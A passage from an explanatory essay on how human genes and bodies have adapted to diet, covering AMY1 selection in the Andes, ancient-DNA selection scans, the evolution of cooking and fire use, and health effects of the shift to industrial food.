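The comparison also suggests that a starchy diet alone isn't enough to favour extra copies, since the Maya have long lived on starchy maize but don't have more copies than the world average. Perhaps the high-copy version was too rare among their ancestors, or something else about life in the Andes made it useful there. Quinoa may also have contributed to selection in the Andes. Nature Asia's *Andean populations show genetic adaptation to starch-rich diets* (2026) notes that early farmers there adopted this starchy crop as well as potatoes, and dates the change from foraging to farming between 10,000 and 6,000 years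 ago. If the later date is right for potatoes, selection began before people farmed them, and people may have been eating wild tubers.

Biologists also do not know what the extra copies do for the people who carry them. The pancreas makes amylase too, so people with little of it in their saliva can still digest starch. In a news report by Dunham, Luane Landau, joint first author of the study, called better processing of starchy food "one hypothesis". Archaeology Magazine's *Genetic Study Offers Clues to Survival in the Peruvian Andes* (2026) mentions possible effects on gut microbes, metabolism and immunity. The copies may also affect teeth, but the evidence conflicts. One study found more amylase activity in children without tooth decay, while another, of 32 men, found that those with more amylase had worse teeth.

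The evidence for selection is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause of it. Gokcumen told Live Science that an advantage of this size implies that people with few copies lost more pregnancies or had fewer children. Researchers could test the dietary explanation by measuring how much energy people with different copy numbers absorb from the same potatoes.

### How long a small advantage takes

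An advantage of 1.24 per cent sounds small, but it compounds. The odds of a variant are its frequency divided by the frequency of the alternatives. An advantage of s per copy multiplies these odds by about 1 + s each generation, so their natural logarithm rises by about s. The number of generations a variant needs to rise from frequency p₀ to frequency p₁ is therefore roughly:

t = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / s

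A rise from 10 to 90 per cent increases the odds 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, and dividing this by 0.0124 gives 354 generations. That is about 7,100 years with 20-year generations. With the 29-year generations that Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) assume in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, it is about 10,300 years, nearly the whole history of farming.

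The rise could be slower. The University at Buffalo describes the 1.24 per cent as the advantage of people with about 10 or more copies, who would usually have inherited the high-copy version from both parents. If inheriting it from only one parent gives half that advantage, the same rise takes about 709 generations.

A rare variant also spreads slowly at first. With a selective advantage of 1.24 per cent, a variant carried on one chromosome in 10,000 needs 566 generations to reach 10 per cent. This may explain why Europeans milked cows for 2,000 years with so little sign of lactase persistence, even though selection may have favoured it from the start. Niche construction theorists would call this delay "inertia".

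Industrial food has existed for far less time. In the 250 years since industry began, or about 12 generations of 20 years, a variant with the full Andean advantage would have risen from 10 per cent to about 11.5 per cent. During the century in which fructose consumption grew by 500 per cent, it would have risen from 10 per cent to only 10.6 per cent. A variant would need an advantage of about 42 per cent in every generation to go from 10 to 90 per cent in 250 years.

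### Selection across West Eurasia

Milk and starch might be unusual cases that biologists know about only because selection on them was so strong. Akbari and colleagues looked for selection across the whole genome in 15,836 ancient people, who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people.

Migration was the main difficulty in detecting selection, because when newcomers replace the residents of a region, thousands of variants become more or less common there without any selection. Akbari and colleagues used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be in each population, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. A variant that became steadily more common in many places, by more than ancestry could explain, was probably under selection.

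They found 479 such variants, each with a probability of more than 99 per cent. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found about 21 at most. Variants linked to immunity and inflammation were especially common, and selection on them intensified in the Bronze Age, after farming had spread. *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving* (Brouillette, 2026) reports that selection was more intense in the past 5,000 years than in the 5,000 before.

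Most of this selection was weaker than in the Andes. The median coefficient was 0.86 per cent, but Akbari and colleagues count time in units of two generations, so a variant's log odds change by only about 0.0043 per generation. At this rate a variant would take about 1,020 generations, or nearly 30,000 years, to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which is longer than most diets or diseases last. Akbari and colleagues found that selection reversed on several variants, including one that raises the risk of tuberculosis. That variant's frequency rose to about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent.

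The results also show that genetic change need not make people healthier on the food they eat. A variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the last 4,000 years. People with two copies are 19 times as likely to have the disease or gluten sensitivity. Selection favoured the variant even though Europeans had already been eating wheat for thousands of years when it began to spread. Akbari and colleagues suspect that it protected against an infection.

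They also combined the small effects of many variants into scores that predict traits in people today. The score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, or 345 generations. This is far slower than Laland and Brown thought possible, which was one standard deviation in 25 generations, although the score reflects only some of the relevant genes and is not the trait itself.

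Akbari and colleagues say the decline could fit Neel's idea that "thrifty" genes for storing fat became harmful once people produced their own food. They acknowledge that early farmers' skeletons often show signs of poor nutrition, which counts against this interpretation. If Neel was right, selection has been removing thrifty genes from farming populations for millennia, so fewer remain to explain obesity today.

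The scores are easy to misuse because some of them predict intelligence test results, income and years of schooling, and those scores rose. Akbari and colleagues warn that such traits could not have existed in societies without writing or wages, so selection must have acted on something else. A variant may also have spread because it sits beside a useful one. Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought* states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

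The number of variants counted as selected depends on the method. The raw test exaggerated its results, so Akbari and colleagues set their threshold at the point beyond which stronger signals were no more likely to be linked to traits in living people. Simulations supported this choice, but it is less direct than an ordinary significance test. Of 38 genome regions that earlier studies had identified outside the main immune region, only 18 passed the new test.

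Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found only 31 significant signals of selection. They had fewer people and used different tests, so their lower count does not refute Akbari and colleagues' count of 479. It does suggest that the exact figure deserves less confidence than the conclusion that selection has continued. Akbari and colleagues themselves estimate that sustained selection in one direction accounts for only about 2 per cent of the changes in gene frequencies, and that migration, chance and other forces account for the rest.

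### What this means for a modern diet

Eaton and Konner's premise that human genes have changed little since people began to farm now looks too strong. Abigail Bigham, the other senior researcher in the Andean study, told the University at Buffalo that human metabolic pathways "are not simply a product of that Paleolithic past". Laland and Brown were right to expect genes to respond to environments that people had made, but the response took thousands of years.

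Genetic change can also create new mismatches. Curtis notes that the European lactase variant is associated with obesity in modern populations. An adaptation that helped people get more energy from milk may be a disadvantage where food is plentiful, though the association doesn't prove that the variant causes weight gain.

Hygiene may be a similar case. According to *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, selection has made human immunity more active over the last 10,000 years. Part of the mismatch between the immune system and modern cleanliness may therefore date from crowded farming villages rather than the Pleistocene. If so, foragers are an imperfect baseline for allergy research.

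Genes may adapt even more slowly to industrial food, because so few children die. If 99 of every 100 children reach adulthood, a gene that prevented all the other deaths would raise survival by only about 1 per cent, less than the estimated advantage of the Andean version of *AMY1*. Diet could still impose stronger selection by affecting how many children people have. The practical remedies for people eating industrial food now are therefore to change the food or what they choose to eat. Gokcumen imagines diets suited to each person's DNA, in which someone with few copies of *AMY1* might eat fewer potatoes or cook them differently.

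## Cooking: a body that depends on prepared food

Cooking is far older than dairying or potato farming, so human bodies have had much longer to adapt to it. The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans have small teeth, weak jaws and short guts because cooking softened and partly broke down their ancestors' food. If he is right, people made part of the ancestral environment themselves, and human bodies were never suited to a purely wild diet.

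According to *The discovery of fire by humans*, apes in tropical forest can live on fruit and soft plants all year, but hominins in more open country could not, especially in the dry season. They had to eat more meat, roots and tubers, which are hard to digest raw. They probably ate some cooked food by accident at first, when they searched burnt ground after a wildfire. Wrangham and his colleagues think cooking began with *Homo erectus*, about 1.7 million years ago. This species had longer legs than earlier hominins, and males and females were closer in size. Its teeth were sometimes as small, for its body size, as those of people today.

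It is easier to show that present-day humans are adapted to cooked food than that cooking produced *Homo erectus*. Carmody and Wrangham (2009) argue that people probably took up cooking more than 250,000 years ago, which gave the body enough time to adapt. Lynch and Lande's model supports this. Even if selection were so weak that the gap between a trait's average and its optimum took 11,600 years to halve, less than a millionth of the gap would remain after 250,000 years. But Wrangham's explanation for the small teeth of *Homo erectus* requires people to have been cooking well over a million years earlier than that.

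### How much energy cooking adds

Heat makes starch granules swell and burst, which exposes the starch to amylase, the enzyme whose gene multiplied in human ancestors. Heat also unfolds proteins and weakens the tissue around them. Carmody and Wrangham quote an earlier description of cooking as a way of "externalizing part of the digestive process". A person who eats cooked food can manage with a smaller gut, which uses less energy.

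Researchers had long known that cooking increases the energy people get from starchy food, but nobody had tested meat. *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham, 2011) compared mice fed raw, cooked and pounded food. The mice gained more energy from cooked meat than from raw, and cooking increased the energy they gained more than pounding did.

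*Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* describes a further experiment, in which 24 adult male mice ate only beef or only sweet potato for five days. Some had unlimited raw food, some had unlimited cooked food, and some had restricted rations of cooked food. The mice with unlimited cooked food took in fewer calories than the mice on raw food, but they kept their weight while the mice on raw food lost weight. If the groups were equal in size, each had only four mice, but the difference in weight is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

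*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* reports a different result. Mice fed raw meat and mice fed cooked meat ate similar amounts over four days, and their weights changed by about the same amount. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* calls the mouse evidence on meat inconclusive and adds that the experiments excluded the loss of fat from the meat, which can be considerable when it roasts over an open fire.

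The evidence for plants is stronger. The same paper cites estimates that cooking raises the digestibility of starch by 14 to 23 per cent, of protein by 12.7 per cent and of fat by 3.7 per cent. If the last two figures also applied to meat, cooking a piece with half its energy in protein and half in fat would add about 8 per cent to the energy a person got from it. Losing about a sixth of the fat to the fire would cancel that gain. Cooking may still make meat safer and easier to chew, but the energy argument is stronger for tubers.

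### Chewing and feeding time

Humans also spend very little time eating. In *Phylogenetic Rate Shifts in Feeding Time During the Evolution of Homo*, Organ, Nunn and colleagues (2011) compared humans with other primates, using body mass and the evolutionary relationships between species to predict how long a primate like us should spend feeding. Including those relationships avoids treating related species as independent cases. They predicted that humans would spend 48 per cent of their daily activity feeding, but humans actually spend 4.7 per cent. In a 12-hour day, that is about 34 minutes instead of nearly six hours.

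Cooking may not account for all of this large difference, because people also grind grain, cut food with knives and grow crops they have bred to be soft. Feeding time also excludes the work of preparing food. Tukanoan women spend a quarter of the day processing cassava, and including that time brings their total much closer to that of other primates. But each woman's work feeds a whole family, while people almost always have to chew their own food.

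In 2016, Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman tested whether methods simpler than cooking could have allowed teeth to shrink. They had people chew meat and starchy roots, and examined how much chewing effort would be saved by slicing the meat and pounding the roots. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reports that preparing food with stone tools significantly reduced the demands of chewing. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* quotes their conclusion that stone tools and meat together first made it possible for selection to favour smaller teeth and jaws.

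The experiment shows that slicing and pounding could have been enough to start the change, but not that they did. The people who did the chewing were also modern humans, whose teeth and jaws differ from those of the hominins in question. But stone tools have a great advantage over fire as an explanation, because archaeologists know that hominins had them early enough.

### Whether people can live on raw food

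In 1999 Corinna Koebnick and colleagues published a survey of people in Germany who chose to eat little or no cooked food. Many were underweight, and many of the younger women had irregular periods or none at all, particularly those on the strictest diets. The menstrual changes directly affect fitness, because a woman who has stopped ovulating cannot conceive.

Surveys of this kind cannot isolate the effect of cooking, because people who choose raw food often avoid meat as well, and some may have been thin or unwell before they changed their diet. But the survey may also understate the difficulty of living without fire. Germans can buy fruit bred to be soft and sweet all year, and can press or blend what they do not want to chew, while a forager eating wild plants in a dry season would have none of this help.

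Cooking releases energy from food, and *Nutritional Intake and Biomarker Status in Strict Raw Food Eaters* notes that heat also kills germs and destroys some natural toxins. But heat can also destroy nutrients and create harmful compounds such as acrylamide, both of which are among the reasons people give for avoiding cooked food.

Carmody (2012), in *Energetic Consequences of Thermal and Non-Thermal Food Processing*, suggests that preparing food "may even be compulsory" for humans. This claim is safer than saying that cooking is compulsory, since some people might be able to live on pounded, fermented and carefully chosen raw foods. *Burn Selection* reports that every known preindustrial human culture could make fire or at least keep one going. We would expect this whether fire was necessary for survival or merely very useful.

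### Using fire, making it and cooking every day

Hominins could have used fire long before they could make it, by carrying a burning branch home from a wildfire and feeding the fire for as long as it lasted. Even hominins who could light a fire whenever they needed one would not necessarily have cooked daily. Wrangham's hypothesis requires daily cooking, because an occasional roasted root would hardly have changed which teeth or guts selection favoured.

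The oldest good evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Archaeologists had already found ash, burnt bone and heat-damaged stone there in a layer about a million years old. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes an older layer, formed between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. Owls had covered the cave floor with pellets full of small mammal bones, some of which had burnt.

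Marin-Monfort and colleagues shone blue light on the bones and viewed them through a red filter, which makes burnt bone glow red. They also used infrared spectroscopy to look for changes in the bone mineral. Both methods identified all 32 white and grey bones from the older layer as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres from the cave entrance, too deep for a wildfire to have reached them, so hominins must have brought the fire in.

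Marin-Monfort and colleagues think the true date is near the older end of the range. If so, hominins were bringing fire into the cave at about the time *Homo erectus* appeared. However, the burnt bones come from owls' meals, and there is no evidence of cooking in the cave. The researchers think hominins probably collected fire from wildfires and kept it alight for a while.

At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, people repeatedly lit or tended fires about 780,000 years ago in the same places, which the excavators interpret as hearths. In 2022 Irit Zohar and colleagues reported that fish teeth from the site had been exposed to moderate heat, which they took as evidence of cooking. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* points out that nobody has found fire-striking tools there, so the people may have gathered their fire rather than made it.

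The earliest evidence of fire-making, published in *Nature* in December 2025, comes from Barnham in eastern England. Fires there repeatedly heated a patch of clay to more than 700 °C about 400,000 years ago. Near the burnt remains, excavators found two small fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is extremely rare in the area, so people probably carried it there. The previous earliest evidence of this technique came from northern France and was about 50,000 years old.

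Although there are only two fragments, Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist outside the team who is generally sceptical of such claims, found them convincing. It is less certain who made the fires. Davis reports in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* that there are no human fossils at Barnham. Researchers infer that the people were early Neanderthals because a skull of about the same age from Swanscombe, also in England, almost certainly belonged to one.

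Wildfires are seasonal and hard to predict (Rott 2025), but a group that can strike a spark can cook whenever it has dry fuel. Marie Soressi, another archaeologist who did not take part in the study, told Science News that people may have invented fire-making and then lost it because populations were so small. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak in much the same way. If groups often lost fire-making and survived, they cannot yet have depended completely on fire, unless they could keep one burning or get one from neighbours.

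### Small teeth came before good evidence of regular fire

The main objection to Wrangham's hypothesis is that the anatomy changed too early. Small teeth appeared about 1.7 million years ago, around 1.3 million years before the fires at Barnham. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, describe evidence linking hominins with fire before 500,000 years ago as rare and limited to a handful of sites. *Organic geochemical evidence of human-controlled fires at Acheulean site of Valdocarros II* reports no sign of long-lasting fires or repeated use of hearths before about 528,000 years ago. This fits the early Spanish sites the paper discusses, but the excavators of Gesher Benot Ya'aqov would disagree.

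The change in anatomy may have begun earlier. *Bite force production and the origin of Homo* models the skull of *Homo habilis*, a species older than *Homo erectus*. Biting hard with the back teeth would have risked pulling its jaw joint apart, as it does in modern humans. The earliest members of our genus were therefore already poorly suited to food that needs forceful chewing. If cooking caused this too, it must have begun before *Homo erectus* appeared.

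Defenders of early cooking reply that old hearths rarely survive. Wind and rain scatter ash, and burnt soil in the open can erode. Stepka and colleagues used spectroscopy to detect heating at Evron Quarry, in Israel, which had no visible signs of fire. Fire-making tools can also disappear. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* explains that pyrite breaks down in humid air, so many pieces have probably disintegrated.

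Cooking is especially hard to detect. The infrared method used at Wonderwerk detects burnt bone only if it reached about 537 °C, and bone inside a roasting joint stays much cooler. People could therefore roast meat every night and leave bones that test as unburnt.

These points explain why evidence of early cooking might be missing, but they are not evidence that anyone cooked. Archaeologists could test the hypothesis by applying the new methods to many *Homo erectus* sites. Where burnt material could have survived, traces of fire should turn up at a large share of sites if people cooked daily, but at few of them if people used fire only when they happened to find it.

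Slicing and pounding food are another possible explanation for the early change in teeth. On this view, stone tools and meat first reduced the need for large teeth, and cooking made chewing and digestion even easier once it became common. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* suggests that hominins with smaller teeth could then have become "locked into" preparing their food because they could no longer manage it as well without tools. The hominin *Paranthropus* may also have made stone tools but kept its large teeth, so tools may have had this effect only in species that relied on them for food.

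This sequence fits the archaeological evidence better than Wrangham's, but his broader point still holds. Whether hominins first softened their food with stones or with fire, they had changed the selection on their own teeth long before *Homo sapiens* existed. In niche construction terms, preparing food was counteractive at first, because it offset the difficulty of eating tough food. It became inceptive when it favoured bodies that devoted less to chewing and digestion.

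### Whether large brains needed cooking

Large brains use a great deal of energy, so biologists have asked how hominins could supply it. *Impact of Carnivory on Human Development and Evolution* describes one proposal, that a large brain could evolve only if another organ that uses a lot of energy, such as the gut, became smaller. Cooked food would allow this because a small gut can digest it. But the paper itself emphasises meat, and its model of weaning in mammals implies that eating meat explains why humans wean their children much earlier than great apes do.

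*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that hominins could have fed a large brain on raw food by foraging for five or six hours a day. Organ and colleagues would expect a primate of our size to spend about that long feeding. The comparison is rough, because foraging includes searching for food as well as eating it.

How much cooking helped depends on whether food was hard to find or hard to digest. The human brain uses perhaps 300 to 400 calories a day. If a person got 1,000 calories a day from starch, cooking it would supply roughly another 140 to 230 calories, or about half of what the brain needs. But *A bioenergetic approach* gives an average return of 1,443 calories for each hour spent gathering plant food. At that rate, an extra quarter of an hour of gathering would supply all the energy the brain needs. Cooking also takes effort,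 because someone has to collect the fuel.

However, the average may be misleading because it assumes that people can absorb nearly all the energy in raw plants. Wrangham's argument also concerns the dry season, when the best foods run out. Someone who already spends the day digging and chewing tough roots cannot easily eat more of them, so getting a fifth more energy from each root could keep her alive. The same paper proposes that people first kept fires to guard large carcasses from other animals and to preserve the meat. This would explain why people kept fires without cooking regularly, but it would also have given them many chances to discover roast meat.

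Cooking could therefore have helped larger brains evolve without being necessary. Better hunting, more meat, pounded roots and shared food could each have supplied some of the energy they needed. The case for cooking would be stronger if brain growth had accelerated when hominins began using fire regularly, but archaeologists do not yet know when that was.

### What dependence on cooking proves

The evidence is strong that people today depend on prepared food, and fairly strong that most of them need some of it cooked. This refutes the idea that human nature was complete before technology began to change it, and supports Laland and Brown's view that an invention can become part of the environment to which people are well adapted. Someone who gives up cooked food to eat more naturally is giving up something human bodies have probably relied on for hundreds of thousands of years.

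But their bodies adapted to particular kinds of preparation over a very long time. Industrial food has existed for about 250 years, a thousandth of the time that Carmody and Wrangham allowed for adaptation to cooking. Pounding, cooking, milling and refining have also all made food softer and its energy easier to absorb, and steady change in one direction can leave adaptation far behind.

Jaws are a likely example. According to *A dental revolution*, jaws develop partly in response to chewing during childhood, and researchers attribute the crowded, crooked teeth common in industrial societies to softer food. Children who eat cooked tubers still have to chew, so a jaw can be well suited to cooked food but still grow too small on an industrial diet.

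The energy from cooking may also have changed from a benefit to a problem. The Harvard announcement of the 2011 mouse experiment, *Study finds cooking increases energy from meat, may have driven human evolution* (2011), raises the question of whether extra energy is still an advantage for people who already have too much. A boiled tuber supplies starch along with fibre and plenty of water, and takes some time to eat, whereas a soft drink supplies sugar that needs no chewing and can be finished in a minute. A body that evolved to depend on cooked tubers may therefore still be badly suited to soft drinks.

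## What happens to health when industrial food replaces traditional diets

The soft drink is one small part of a wider change in how people eat and work. In 1993 the nutritionist Barry Popkin named this change the nutrition transition. Traditional staples give way to industrially processed food, and people do less physical work. Popkin described five patterns, which *Nutrition Transition in Europe* and *Explaining socioeconomic inequality in food consumption patterns among households with women* summarise:

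| Pattern | Typical food | Work and health |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting food | Plenty of fibre, little saturated fat | Hunting and gathering |
| Famine | Mostly cereals | Heavy farm labour, famines, nutritional deficiencies |
| Receding famine | Fewer starchy staples, more fruit, vegetables and animal protein | Industrial farming, rising incomes |
| Degenerative disease | More fat, sugar and processed food, less fibre | Sedentary lives, chronic disease |
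| Behavioural change | Fewer calories, more vegetables and unrefined carbohydrates | Deliberate exercise |

One country can contain several patterns at once. In Pakistan, 31 per cent of women in the poorest tenth of the population are underweight, while 66 per cent of those in the richest tenth are overweight or obese, according to *Socioeconomic inequalities in the prevalence of underweight, overweight, and obesity among women*. The paper also suggests that the richest women in a few countries, including Colombia and Peru, may be entering the fifth pattern.

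### Why poorer countries change faster

*Taxation of unprocessed sugar or sugar‐added foods for reducing their consumption* reports that between 1963 and 2003, calories from sugar in low- and middle-income countries rose by 127 per cent, from meat by 119 per cent and from vegetable oil by 199 per cent. In China, calories from vegetable oil rose by 680 per cent. The percentages for oil are so large partly because people in these countries had eaten so little of it before.

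*Food consumption trends and drivers* reports that China also began the transition at a much lower national income than the United States or western Europe. Falling prices let even poor people buy more fat and animal products, and rapidly changing countries import more food from industrial ones. Because a country can import cheap oil, milling machinery and refrigerators already developed elsewhere, changes that took Europeans and Americans several generations can happen together.

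The transition also reaches rural areas. *Dietary Patterns as Characterized by Food Processing Levels* found that some rural women in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda ate a diet of bought bread, snacks, sugar, rice and pasta. In 2011, *Diet and mortality rates in Sub-Saharan Africa* placed more than half of the region's countries in the early stages of the transition and warned that chronic disease could spread there faster than it had in the West.

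### Turkana herders and city dwellers

Comparing rich countries with foraging peoples mixes the effects of diet with those of ancestry. The Turkana of north-west Kenya allow a better comparison, because some still herd animals in the desert while others have moved to towns. Herders traditionally get 62 per cent of their calories from milk and 12 per cent from meat, fat and blood.

In *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020) studied 1,226 Turkana adults in 44 places. They took ten measurements, including weight for height, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and counted how many exceeded the limits that American doctors use. Among herders, 4 per cent of measurements exceeded the limits, and no one was obese. The share of measurements over the limits was about 7 per cent among Turkana who had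 given up herding but stayed in the countryside, and 13 per cent among those in towns.

The rural people who no longer herded often ate sugar, salt and cooking oil, but when Lea and colleagues tested each of ten measurements separately, they found no significant difference between these people and the herders. Some bought food may therefore do little harm to people who stay active and eat modestly. People in towns differed clearly from the herders, although body fat and blood sugar were worse only among women.

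Town life accounted for only part of the difference between rural Turkana and Americans. In the American sample, 39 per cent of measurements exceeded the limits, and the urban Turkana figure was about a fifth of the way from the rural figure to the American one. This comparison is less reliable than the one among Turkana because Turkana and Americans differ in ancestry.

Lea and colleagues also tested the idea that children's bodies prepare for the conditions they are born into. If so, people born in poor rural places should suffer most when they move to towns, but they did not. Being born in a crowded place and living in a town as an adult were each associated with worse health, and the two effects added together.

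The urban Turkana were not assigned to towns at random, and those who moved there may already have been richer or heavier. Most had moved, since only about a fifth lived within 10 kilometres of their birthplace. The link with birthplace makes these earlier differences less likely to be the whole explanation, because people don't choose where they are born, though their parents' choice of where to live could still matter. Stress is another possible cause, but the researchers did not measure it. They also lacked records of heart attacks and deaths, so they could show a higher risk of disease but not higher rates of disease.

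Daasanach herders elsewhere in the region show a similar pattern. Among 225 adults, those who lived closer to a market had higher blood pressure, and richer people had more body fat, according to *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health*. Where food is scarce, money lets people eat more, so it is hard to separate the effect of income from that of industrial food.

### The Tsimane and Mexican migrants

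The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia farm, fish and hunt. In 2017 Hillard Kaplan and colleagues published heart scans of 705 Tsimane adults aged 40 to 94. The scans measured calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of the fatty deposits that cause heart attacks. About 85 per cent had none, as did nearly two-thirds of those over 75, which would be exceptional in an industrial country.

About half of the Tsimane had high levels of inflammation, probably from infections, yet their arteries were healthy. This suggests that inflammation alone isn't enough to damage arteries. Their low cholesterol, active lives and diet are plausible explanations, but the scans can't show which matters most. Kaplan compared the Tsimane with people of other ancestries, so inherited differences might also contribute.

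Researchers can compare Mexicans who migrate to the United States with those who stay, but healthy people may be more likely to migrate. In 2008 Luis Rubalcava and colleagues checked this with a survey that had recorded Mexicans' health before some of them left, and found that health predicted migration only weakly. Noreen Goldman and colleagues used the same survey in 2014 and found that recent migrants were much more likely than people who stayed to report that their health had worsened. They reported this within a year or two of migrating, which is very fast for a chronic disease caused by diet. The journey, hard jobs and separation from family could explain the change just as well as diet.

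In a 2016 trial, Margarita Santiago-Torres and colleagues gave 53 healthy women of Mexican descent in the United States a traditional Mexican diet for 24 days and a typical American diet for another 24. The traditional diet included maize tortillas, beans and vegetables. Both diets supplied enough calories to keep the women's weight steady. Insulin was about 14 per cent lower on the Mexican diet, which suggests their bodies were responding better to insulin. The same women ate both diets, so income, ancestry and selective migration cannot explain the difference. The trial was too short to show whether the Mexican diet prevents diabetes.

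### Whether genes have different effects in towns

Herding in a desert may have favoured genes that are less useful, or even harmful, in a town. Lea, Caldas and colleagues analysed 367 genomes from the Turkana and their neighbours in *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (2025). They found strong selection near *STC1*, a gene that helps the kidneys respond to dehydration. They estimate the selective advantage at about 4 per cent per generation, more than three times the Andean figure for *AMY1*, but urge caution about this number.

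Blood tests of 447 Turkana showed that markers of kidney function differed between town and desert. Live Science's *Unique gene variants in the Turkana people of Kenya* reports a suggestion that the variant which helped people in the desert may now strain their kidneys in towns. Researchers have yet to show this. They would need to compare people with and without the variant in both places, and people without it are rare. The versions of the DNA with the strongest signs of selection have frequencies of up to 84 per cent. At that frequency, only about 2.6 per cent of people, or 11 of the 447, would carry no copy.

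In *Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments*, Watowich, Petersen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct test by studying the *APOE* ε4 variant in 1,105 Turkana and 861 Orang Asli in Malaysia. The variant is common in both groups. In industrial countries, people with two copies have about 12 times the usual risk of Alzheimer's disease.

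The variant raised cholesterol by a similar amount in remote villages and in towns. Among the Orang Asli, its effects on immune cells seemed to depend on the setting, but the evidence was weak, and the Turkana did not show this pattern. Earlier work had found that Tsimane women with the variant had up to half a child more than other women. Watowich and colleagues did not find this advantage, but they calculated that their study had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

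The cholesterol result is evidence against the simple idea that industrial life makes a harmless gene harmful. The disease itself could still result from a mismatch, because the same rise in cholesterol may do less damage to someone whose cholesterol is otherwise low.

*Precision nutrition across climates* (Pathak, Kolesnikova and colleagues, 2025) lists another candidate from the Arctic, a variant of the gene *TBC1D4* that may have suited a low-carbohydrate diet but now greatly raises the risk of diabetes on a high-carbohydrate one. Doctors could advise carriers to eat less sugar and starch even before geneticists settle how the variant became common.

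### Housing predicts health better than diet

Industrial food usually arrives with roads, wages, electricity and desk jobs. In *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes in about 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli. They scored each person on up to nine scales, covering areas such as housing, possessions, work and diet, and tested how well each scale predicted 16 measures of health. In both groups, possessions and local infrastructure were better predictors than diet, which was among the worst, although the researchers had expected bought food to be the best.

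A house cannot raise cholesterol directly, but Watowich and colleagues suspect that roads and power lines mark places where people have been buying processed food for longer and moving less. Their scale for bought food also covered only sugar, salt and cooking oil, and relied on people's memories of what they usually ate, whereas an interviewer can see whether a house has electric light.

Poor measurement can make an important cause look unimportant. Suppose diet really explains 10 per cent of the variation in body fat and housing 7 per cent. If half the variation in people's answers about food is random error, diet will appear to explain only 5 per cent, and housing will look like the better predictor. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control what people eat.

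### Feeding trials

In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the first such trial of ultra-processed food, which consists largely of industrial ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a hospital for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on each diet contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked.

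Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. On average, they gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the other, a difference of 1.8 kilograms. Body fat could explain about half of that difference, since an extra 500 calories a day for 14 days comes to 7,000 calories, enough for about 0.9 kilograms of fat. The rest was probably mostly water.

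The trial gives strong evidence that something about these meals made people overeat, but the meals differed in more than processing. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals had nearly twice as many calories per gram, and people ate it faster. In a Japanese trial published in 2024, nine overweight men ate about 800 more calories a day on ultra-processed food and chewed less. Softness and high calorie density may therefore cause much of the harm. Hall presented early results from a second trial that support this, since people overate much less when the ultra-processed meals had fewer calories per gram and less tempting combinations of fat, sugar and salt.

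Samuel Dicken and colleagues ran a longer trial in England, published in 2025. They delivered food to 55 overweight adults, who spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one. Both diets followed the government's advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one, so processing made a difference even when the food met the guidelines. Most participants had eaten a lot of ultra-processed food before the trial, so even the ultra-processed diet was probably an improvement for many of them.

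Calories may not account for all of the harm. In another 2025 trial, Jessica Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men ultra-processed and unprocessed diets for three weeks each. The men gained about a kilogram more fat on the ultra-processed diet, though both diets supplied the same number of calories. Their level of one hormone involved in making sperm also fell. This matters to the argument about fitness, but the trial didn't measure whether the men became less fertile.

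### Diet or inactivity

Industrial work requires less effort, so inactivity could explain much of the weight gain. Amanda McGrosky, Herman Pontzer and colleagues tested this in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (2025), using measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from foragers to office workers. Each person had drunk water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the rate at which these left the body showed how much energy they used.

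People in richer countries used more energy in total, because their bodies were larger. After allowing for body size they used slightly less, but the difference explained only about a tenth of their extra body fat. In the 25 populations with suitable data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that eating more contributes far more to obesity than moving less. The link with ultra-processed food is only a correlation, but the feeding trials make a causal explanation more credible.

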